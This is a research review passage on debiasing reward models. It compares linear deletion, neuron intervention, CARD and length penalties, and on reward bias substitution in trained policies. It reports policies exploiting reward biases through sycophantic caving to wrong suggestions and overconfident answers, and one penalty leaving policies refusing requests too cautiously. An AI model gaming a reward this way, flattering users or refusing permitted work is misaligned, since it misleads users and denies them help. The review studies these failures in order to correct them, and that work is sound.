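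- The help rate is how often a correct suggestion led it to the right answer on questions it otherwise got wrong.

The table averages their results over the four question sets, in per cent.

| Reward model | Caving, before | Caving, after | Help, before | Help, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 67.3 | 64.4 | 43.5 | 29.0 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 45.6 | 34.8 | 47.3 | 25.6 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 25.8 | 18.3 | 43.6 | 25.7 |
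| AllenAI Llama 8B | 51.9 | 50.1 | 81.8 | 28.0 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 29.3 | 24.5 | 39.2 | 26.5 |

The results behind these averages vary widely between question sets. Skywork Qwen 8B's caving rate fell from 36.5 to 16.0 per cent on the reasoning tasks of BigBench, but the AllenAI model's rate rose from 75.6 to 88.7 per cent on grade-school maths. The deletion probably damaged the AllenAI model's ability to judge answers to the maths prompts, since its help rate on them fell from 96.3 to 27.6 per cent. Greater deference to the user is unlikely to explain the rise in caving, because it should have raised the help rate too.

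Fein and colleagues count the lower help rates as a failure because the method could not reduce harmful agreement without also reducing helpful agreement. But any method, linear or not, that made the reward insensitive to the suggestion would also lose the help that correct suggestions provide. The remaining caving to wrong suggestions is better evidence that the deletion failed, because a model that ignored suggestions would not cave at all.

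### Do biases divide into linear and resistant ones?

Fein and colleagues call length, hedging and position "low-complexity" biases because a linear correction can reduce them, and call sycophancy and sensitivity to model style "high-complexity" because they resist it. They don't claim that these labels describe how the network represents the biases. Sensitivity to model style means that rewards correlate with how typical a response is of a particular language model's writing. The average strength of this correlation was only about 0.1, but it reached 0.37 for one combination of reward model and language model.

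As further evidence, they ran a single round of INLP and trained a second classifier on the resulting activations. The table shows each classifier's AUROC, averaged over the five reward models.

| What the classifier separates | First classifier | After deleting one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Long from short responses | 0.97 | 0.63 |
| Hedged from direct answers | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| Answer positions | 0.80 | 0.52 |
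| Model styles | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Agreement with wrong and with correct suggestions | 0.61 | 0.47 |

If a low score after one deletion means that a single direction captured the bias, then a single direction captured style better than length. Style was harder to detect before the deletion, possibly because part of it is encoded nonlinearly, but only a nonlinear probe could show this. Fein and colleagues argue that a simple linear correction cannot work for style, but they report no attempt to delete a style direction from the rewards.

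Unlike the other rows, the last row tests whether the final layer distinguishes deserved from undeserved agreement, not whether it encodes agreement linearly. The equivalent test for length would be to separate long correct solutions from long incorrect ones. The low score helps explain why deleting the agreement direction affected both kinds of agreement.

The final layer may be a poor place to separate sycophantic from genuine agreement. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) reports that, in a language model, the directions for the two are almost orthogonal at layer 25, with a cosine of about 0.07, but partly realign from layer 30 onwards. How the direction is chosen also matters. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) found that the two kinds of agreement occupy different subspaces in layer 8 of Llama 3 8B Instruct, but that a direction calculated from the average difference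 between agreement and disagreement overlapped equally with both. Adding this direction while the model generated text reduced sycophantic agreement by 89 per cent and agreement with correct facts by 14 per cent, from similar starting rates. Both studies examined models that generate text, so their results may not apply to reward models.

Other linear methods have reduced sycophancy. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, used a linear probe to penalise signs of sycophancy inside a reward model, and optimising for the new reward made several language models less sycophantic. *BiasReducer* also reports less sycophancy in policies trained on its edited rewards.

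The evidence therefore supports only the claim that one edit at the final layer works well for some biases and poorly for others. Much of the difference may depend on what the nuisance reveals about the target. In the length and hedging tests, the paired responses give the same answer, so a correction need not reduce accuracy. A user's suggestion can be evidence about the answer, so removing its influence can reduce accuracy. Correcting for confidence labels, which are supposedly among the tractable biases, involved a similar trade-off in the two models whose preferences were already the most informative.

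### Intervening in earlier layers

Formatting is a natural target for edits in earlier layers because the symbols that produce it are visible in the text. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The method switched off ten features that respond to formatting symbols in the first ten layers of six reward models. Accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 points on the hard part of RM-Bench, where the incorrect response has the more elaborate formatting. It fell by 5.1 points on the easy part, where formatting usually favours the correct response.

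Sun and colleagues also tried subtracting the average difference between formatted and plain activations at each layer. Overall accuracy fell from 66–71 per cent to 47–60 per cent, and they conclude that debiasing requires the sparse features. This does not follow, because they subtracted the same vector from every response, formatted or not. The projection that Fein and colleagues use removes only as much of the direction as each response contains. At the final layer, subtracting a fixed vector would lower every reward equally and leave the rankings unchanged.

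Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, act on individual neurons. Their method, CIRM, targets response length, paragraph breaks, words shared with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text:

1. On 500 examples from RewardBench, calculate the rank correlation between each neuron's activation and the amount of each nuisance.
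2. Select the neurons with the most positive and most negative correlations.
3. When scoring a new response, set each selected neuron to its median over the 500 examples.

The selected neurons then have the same values for both responses, so the remaining reward difference is a controlled direct effect, the effect of the response with those neurons held fixed. Fixing them removes all of the bias and nothing else only if they carry all of the nuisance's influence and nothing else. Correlation does not establish either condition, and the other neurons can still carry information about length.

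The tests used two reward models, GRM with 2 billion parameters and FsfairX with 7 billion. CIRM edited 1.7 per cent of the neurons in GRM and 0.085 per cent in FsfairX. Shinoda and colleagues also used each reward model to choose the best and worst of five responses to each of about 60,000 prompts, then trained language models on these choices. The table compares CIRM with subtracting a fixed penalty per character. The last three rows describe Llama 3 8B after this training. Its win rate is against GPT-4 Turbo, and the length-controlled win rate adjusts for differences in length.

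| Measure | GRM | With CIRM | With penalty | FsfairX | With CIRM | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench accuracy, easy part (%) | 86.7 | 86.2 | 84.0 | 88.4 | 89.0 | 82.4 |
| RM-Bench accuracy, hard part (%) | 45.7 | 47.6 | 51.3 | 49.8 | 49.0 | 59.6 |
| Chosen response is the longer one (%) | 54.9 | 51.7 | 25.7 | 63.2 | 63.4 | 41.1 |
| Policy's win rate (%) | 47.5 | 50.1 | 40.2 | 49.7 | 51.2 | 46.9 |
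| Policy's length-controlled win rate (%) | 37.5 | 41.9 | 44.5 | 37.8 | 39.5 | 44.0 |
| Policy's average response length | 2,193 | 2,201 | 1,571 | 2,368 | 2,345 | 1,881 |

Shinoda and colleagues emphasise that CIRM avoids the length penalty's losses on the easy part, but it also changed much less than the penalty did. With FsfairX, the chosen responses were longer just as often as before, and the shares with more bold text and exclamation marks rose slightly. The policy's win rate still improved, so a weaker preference for these features cannot explain the gain. With GRM, bias fell more clearly, and the share of chosen responses with more exclamation marks also fell, from 67.6 to 61.9 per cent. The evidence for CIRM covers the output and the behaviour of trained policies. It does not show how much of each nuisance the edited activations still encode, which would require a new probe on them.

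### Computing the reward from bias-free variables

*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) introduces CARD, a training method that aims to separate the nuisance before any reward head exists. CARD assumes that two kinds of hidden variables generate each text. The spurious variables depend on a nuisance label S, such as response length, and the bias-free variables are independent of it. A variational autoencoder compresses each text into two corresponding blocks and learns to rebuild the text from them, while an HSIC penalty discourages dependence between the bias-free block and S. The developer then discards the spurious block and trains a reward model on the bias-free one.

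Ng and colleagues prove that the learned block contains exactly the information in the true bias-free variables if the model matches the data distribution and two assumptions hold. The first is that the function from hidden variables to text is invertible. The second is that every event that depends on the spurious variables has a different probability for at least two values of S. The second assumption rules out the earlier example, in which the effects of length on programming and casual prompts cancel.

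They say two values of S can be enough, but the second assumption then fails even in simple cases. Suppose a spurious variable is normally distributed with variance 1, and its mean is 0 for one value of S and 1 for the other. Its distance from 0.5 has the same distribution for both values of S; for example, the distance is less than 1 with 62 per cent probability in each case. A block that stored this distance would therefore be independent of S while depending entirely on the spurious variable. Adding values of S with other means would reveal the dependence.

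The definition of "bias-free" can also exclude qualities that make an answer better. If better answers tend to be longer, those qualities depend on length and so count as spurious. A second theorem needs no nuisance label, but requires several human raters whose rewards are linear in the hidden variables. Every rater must care about all the bias-free variables, and no spurious variable may influence every rater. If every rater favoured long answers, the method would treat length as a legitimate part of quality.

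On synthetic data with a two-valued S, the true and learned bias-free variables predicted each other with an average R² of 0.83, where 1 is perfect. This is evidence about encoding, but only for data whose hidden variables the researchers knew. The tests on text instead measured the output. In one, the phrase from the test of DIR accompanied correct answers during training, and the strength of this association varied across versions of the test data. CARD's lowest accuracy on any version was 63 per cent, compared with 47 for an ordinary reward model and 49 for random scores. A planted phrase is a much simpler nuisance than the agreement that Fein and colleagues studied, and Ng and colleagues did not train a policy on the rewards.

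In another test, positive shoe reviews in the training data mentioned colour and negative ones mentioned size. The lowest accuracy was 31 per cent for an ordinary reward model and 60 per cent for CARD. A reward model that used both of CARD's blocks reached 55 per cent, so discarding the spurious block added only 5 of the 29 percentage points gained. Discarding it had a larger effect on a direct measure of reliance on the two topics, lowering it from 0.42 to 0.15.

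## What a policy does with a debiased reward

Most tests of debiased reward models use a fixed set of responses, but a policy trained on the reward soon writes different ones. In the earlier example, the reward is the square of the length, measured from the average. On lengths of −1, 0 and 1, its correlation with length is zero. If the policy's responses shift to 0, 1 and 2 on the same scale, the same reward function gives 0, 1 and 4, and the correlation rises to 0.96.

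How far the responses shift depends on the training objective, which is usually the average reward minus β times the policy's Kullback–Leibler divergence from its starting point, π_ref. The best policy under this objective gives each response the probability

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

Suppose the starting policy in the example writes responses of lengths −1, 0 and 1 with a probability of 33 per cent each, and responses of length 2 with a probability of 1 per cent. An audit of 50 of its responses would more likely than not include none of length 2. After training, however, responses of length 2 make up 20 per cent of the policy's output with β = 1 and 85 per cent with β = 0.5. A nonlinear measure of dependence would detect this bias on the original lengths, but it would not detect a bias that appears only at greater lengths.

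### Correcting one feature of the reward

A policy can also respond to the removal of one bias by changing in other ways. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They describe each response by a list of features φ₁, φ₂ and so on, such as length, stated confidence and sycophancy. A regression of the reward on these features over the audit distribution gives each feature a coefficient g. A single-feature correction is any change to the reward that brings one of these coefficients closer to zero. The simplest version subtracts the feature's estimated contribution:

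r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − g_i·φ_i(x, y)

On the audit distribution, the corrected reward has a coefficient of exactly zero for feature i, and the other coefficients stay the same. An audit of feature i's coefficient on those responses passes by construction.

The classification of outcomes compares the best policy for the original reward with the best policy for the corrected one. It depends on how the average true reward changes and on whether the average of any other spurious feature changes. A feature is spurious if, on the audit distribution, it gives no further information about the expected true reward once the prompt and the other features are known.

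| True reward | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The outcome can depend on which responses the developer used to estimate the coefficient. In one of the paper's examples, the reward includes both length and length squared. The regression gives length a coefficient of 1.0 when the audited lengths average zero, and −1.4 when they average −1.5. Subtracting the first estimate lowers the true reward of the resulting policy, while subtracting the second raises it.

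### What an audit can and cannot determine

The paper's first theorem shows that no score computed only from the audit distribution can always distinguish success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the auditor knows the true reward of every audited response. The proof constructs four cases with identical audits and different outcomes.

Each response has three features, called length, confidence and quality. The true reward is quality, and the learned reward is the sum of all three. In the audit, the features are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, so the correction subtracts length and leaves confidence plus quality. The four cases differ only in the starting policy. Its features have the same averages and variances as in the audit, but they are correlated.

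Training on a reward with coefficients c moves the features' averages from zero to Σc/β, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the features under the starting policy. Removing length from the reward therefore lowers the average of each of the other features by its correlation with length, divided by β. The table shows the results for β = 1.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
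|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

In the "harmful substitution" case, average confidence falls from 1.5 to 1, so the policy exploits this second bias less than it did before the correction. The case still counts as substitution because the definition covers changes in either direction, so the label alone does not show that a second bias has grown. The theorem does not depend on confidence falling. If the correlation between length and confidence is −0.5 instead, confidence rises from 0.5 to 1 and the rest of the proof is unaffected.

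The theorem shows that such cases exist, but not that they are common. The theorem holds because the audit contains no information about the starting policy. If the audited responses come from the starting policy and β is known, an auditor can weight them by exp(r/β) and exp(r′/β) to estimate how the two trained policies would behave. Lamparth and colleagues accept this, but warn that the estimate is unreliable when training favours responses that the starting policy rarely produces.

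Audit scores can also be informative without fully predicting the quality of the resulting policy. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which Wen and colleagues (2025) trained ten reward models with different amounts of label noise and judged the resulting policies with other reward models. A reward model's benchmark accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the quality of the policy trained on it. The correlation was 0.75 for best-of-N selection, which samples N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward.

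Accuracy also doesn't reflect changes in scale. Doubling every reward leaves all rankings unchanged but has the same effect on training as halving β. In the earlier example, halving β raised the share of very long responses from 20 to 85 per cent. Debiasing can change the scale considerably, as it did when Fein and colleagues deleted a hedging direction.

According to the second theorem, an auditor can identify the outcome by measuring the true reward and the other spurious features on the outputs of both policies. This is almost true by definition, because these measurements define the outcomes, so the theorem is mainly useful as a list of what to measure. Auditors can only approximate the true reward for open-ended answers, and the result covers only the features they list.

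### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues looked for substitution in practice by training Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on rewards from the Skywork Llama 8B reward model. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several responses to the same prompt. They subtracted λ points from each reward for every 100 tokens in the response, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8. Each setting had four runs of 600 steps with different random seeds.

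They then tested the policies on MMLU's multiple-choice exam questions and on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with free-form answers. For TriviaQA, each policy also stated how likely its answer was to be correct. The AUROC row shows how well this stated confidence separated correct answers from incorrect ones.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
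| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

With λ = 8, the policies wrote shorter responses, as intended, but they answered fewer factual questions correctly and were slightly more confident. Training without the penalty left accuracy and confidence almost unchanged, so the penalty caused these differences. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have seen no problem. The changes at λ = 4 were in the same direction but had borderline statistical significance.

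Lamparth and colleagues classify the result at λ = 8 as harmful substitution. They reason that hedging makes answers longer and that reward models tend to favour confident answers, so a length penalty adds to an existing pressure against hedging. This explanation is plausible, but the gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew by 19 percentage points, of which 15 came from a fall in accuracy and only 4 from a rise in confidence. The experiment did not test whether the policies earned higher rewards by sounding confident. It also did not count refusals, which would lower accuracy on TriviaQA because a refusal doesn't match the correct answer.

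The size of the effect is uncertain too. The 95 per cent interval for TriviaQA accuracy at λ = 8 is 0.29 to 0.52. Each of the four runs was tested on 1,000 questions, so most of this uncertainty must come from differences between runs.

The length penalty had no significant effect on how often the trained policies abandoned a correct answer when a user challenged it, even though sycophancy can also be associated with short answers. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses by eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter on average, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. A feature that correlates with length therefore won't necessarily change when length is penalised, although Lamparth and colleagues measured a different kind of sycophancy.

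### How far the result applies to dropped heads and experts

Unlike dropping a length head, subtracting a penalty lowers the reward with every additional token, even if the reward model did not favour length to begin with. In a separate test on general instructions, the correlation between this reward model's scores and length was only 0.13 within prompts. The policies trained with λ = 8 also wrote shorter responses than the original model, which suggests that the penalty did more than cancel a length bias. It may even have made the reward depend more strongly on length than before, in the opposite direction, in which case it would not meet the paper's own definition of a correction. The quality head in *ODIN* is trained to be uncorrelated with length, so it should give a policy less incentive to shorten responses by omitting hedges.

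Using a head or expert that is later dropped carries another risk, because training alongside a nuisance predictor affects what the kept part learns, whereas subtracting a penalty leaves the original reward model unchanged. Ravichander and colleagues found that a product of experts stopped their classifiers from using one shortcut but increased their use of another. If the same happened in a reward model, it would have the second bias before any policy was trained.

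Retraining can shift a reward model's biases in other ways. Lamparth and colleagues describe how Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) reweighted preference pairs to debias a reward model. Accuracy on one set of easy safety examples fell by 44 percentage points, because the new weights reduced the influence of pairs in which a long, helpful answer was better than a short refusal. The drop appeared on fixed responses, so a broad audit can catch some of these shifts before a policy is trained.

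### Two published corrections under best-of-N selection

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested two published corrections on the five reward models that Fein and colleagues had used. The first deletes a length direction from the final layer. The second, a calibration method from Huang and colleagues (2025), fits a smooth curve to the relation between reward and length, then subtracts the curve's value from each reward. For every prompt, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct generated 64 responses, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest.

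On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, calibration reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when responses to all prompts were pooled. But selection compares only responses to the same prompt, and the average size of the correlation within prompts rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. The table shows the within-prompt correlations for each model. The win rates are adjusted for length and compare the selected responses with those selected by the uncorrected reward model, so 50 per cent means no difference.

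| Reward model | Correlation, uncorrected | Correlation, calibration | Correlation, deletion | Win rate, calibration (%) | Win rate, deletion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4 | 54.4 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7 | 46.2 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1 | 51.5 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2 | 51.7 |
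| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2 | 51.8 |

Calibration reversed the correlation for all three Skywork models, so they favoured shorter responses. On grade-school maths problems, the within-prompt correlations after calibration were positive for all five models and larger than before for the four newer ones. The AllenAI model's accuracy in selecting correct solutions fell from 71.5 to 67.9 per cent.

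These results are strong evidence against relying on pooled correlations, for the reason the two-prompt example illustrated. They are weaker evidence that audits on fixed responses must fail, because an auditor could have computed the within-prompt correlations without training a policy. The AllenAI model is a better example of such an audit failing. Deletion reduced its within-prompt correlation almost to zero, yet its win rate was the lowest in the table. Conversely, calibration gave the smallest Skywork model the strongest preference for short responses in the table, but its win rate improved slightly.

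Most differences in win rate are small, and even the length-adjusted win rate is somewhat sensitive to length. Lamparth and colleagues did not tune the calibration for each reward model or measure other biases in the selected responses, so they cannot tell whether the losses reflect overcorrection or substitution. Lamparth and Fein also developed the deletion method that performed better in this comparison, so an independent comparison would be useful.

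### Thirty methods and the gains they report

In a survey of 30 published methods for reducing biases in preference learning, Lamparth and colleagues found none that reported enough evidence to establish success by their definition. They sorted the methods into three groups:

- Five lowered the measured quality of responses in at least one setting. For two of these, the methods of Huang and colleagues and of Fein and colleagues, the evidence came from the best-of-N test.
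- Twelve improved the policy by some measure, but their evaluations did not adequately track other biases.
- Thirteen did not isolate the effect of the correction on the quality of the policy's responses. These include DIR, from Li and colleagues, and CARD.

The survey shows that the evidence is incomplete, not that most methods fail. Its standard is also very strict. Lamparth and colleagues recommend counting a change as real when it exceeds the sampling error, which shrinks as the sample grows. Few features are exactly uncorrelated with length, so with enough data almost any effective correction would show a slight change in another spurious feature and no longer count as a clean success. They also offer a tolerance based on the size of the change, which would be more useful to a developer.

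Several methods in the second group produced clear gains. When Shen and colleagues used Alpaca as the base model, human judges preferred the policy trained on the main expert's reward to one trained on an ordinary reward 57 per cent of the time, counting ties as half a win. Its responses were also shorter. In *ODIN*, policies trained on the quality head scored higher than ordinary ones at the same response length, with two reinforcement learning algorithms. Zhao and colleagues' bias-fitting method raised length-adjusted win rates and shortened responses in all seven settings they reported. Even the calibration that did poorly in the best-of-N test had raised length-adjusted win rates by about 7 to 9.5 points when Huang and colleagues used it to train policies.

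These consistent gains suggest that substitution doesn't usually outweigh the benefit of debiasing. But most of the evaluations rely on the preferences of human or AI judges, who may share the reward model's bias toward confident answers. Such evaluations could miss the kind of loss that appeared on TriviaQA in the length-penalty experiment.

Other researchers have had less success reproducing the gains from *ODIN*. Bu and colleagues (2025) applied it to another dataset, and an AI judge preferred its policy in 28 per cent of comparisons and the ordinary policy in 31 per cent. But the *ODIN* responses were about a fifth shorter, so this near-tie may still be a good result if the judge favours length. Kim and colleagues (2026) found a length-adjusted win rate of 12.2 per cent for *ODIN* and 19.0 per cent for the ordinary policy. The rate was 17.0 per cent before any reinforcement learning,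 however, so their version of *ODIN* may have failed to train properly.

Bu and colleagues also tested a cruder correction, which balances the lengths of preferred and rejected responses in the training data. The judge preferred the policy trained this way in only 25 per cent of comparisons and the ordinary policy in 45 per cent. The average response fell from 198 tokens before reinforcement learning to 125 after it. This looks like overcorrection, but substitution is also possible because there are no measurements of other biases.

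Miao and colleagues (2025) ran the closest independent parallel to the length-penalty experiment, using the same kind of penalty with three other language models and a different reward model. Response quality still declined late in training, and the policies began to refuse requests too cautiously. Miao and colleagues did not check how often an unpenalised policy refused in this way, so the penalty may not have caused these refusals. If it did, its side effect was excessive caution in one setting and excessive confidence in another, and developers would find it hard to know in advance what to look for.

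### Testing a debiased reward on policy outputs

Lamparth and colleagues recommend several checks, which a developer could apply to a reward model with a dropped head or expert as follows:

1. Train one policy on the ordinary reward and another on the debiased reward, starting from the same model. If this is too expensive, use best-of-N selection.
2. Measure the quality of both policies' responses in a way that does not depend on either reward model, such as accuracy on factual questions.
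3. Measure length, stated confidence and sycophancy in both sets of responses, along with any other bias that the change could plausibly affect.
4. Repeat the comparison with a starting model from a different family.
5. Compute correlations between reward and length within prompts, and report the standard deviation of the rewards before and after debiasing.

The last check helps distinguish a change in what the reward favours from a change in its scale. A developer can also rescale the debiased reward to the original reward's standard deviation before training, so that β has a comparable effect on both policies.

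If the debiased policy is worse, Lamparth and colleagues suggest repeating the test with weaker versions of the correction. With a length head, a developer could do this by training policies on

r_Q + (1 − c)·r_L

where r_Q and r_L are the scores from the quality and length heads. Setting c to 0 gives the full score that was fitted to human preferences, and setting it to 1 drops the length head completely. If an intermediate value gives a better policy than the full score does, dropping the head was too strong a correction. If every value makes the policy worse, the length head was probably supplying useful information about quality. The developer can run this test only if the length head is still available, so it should be kept until the policy has been evaluated.
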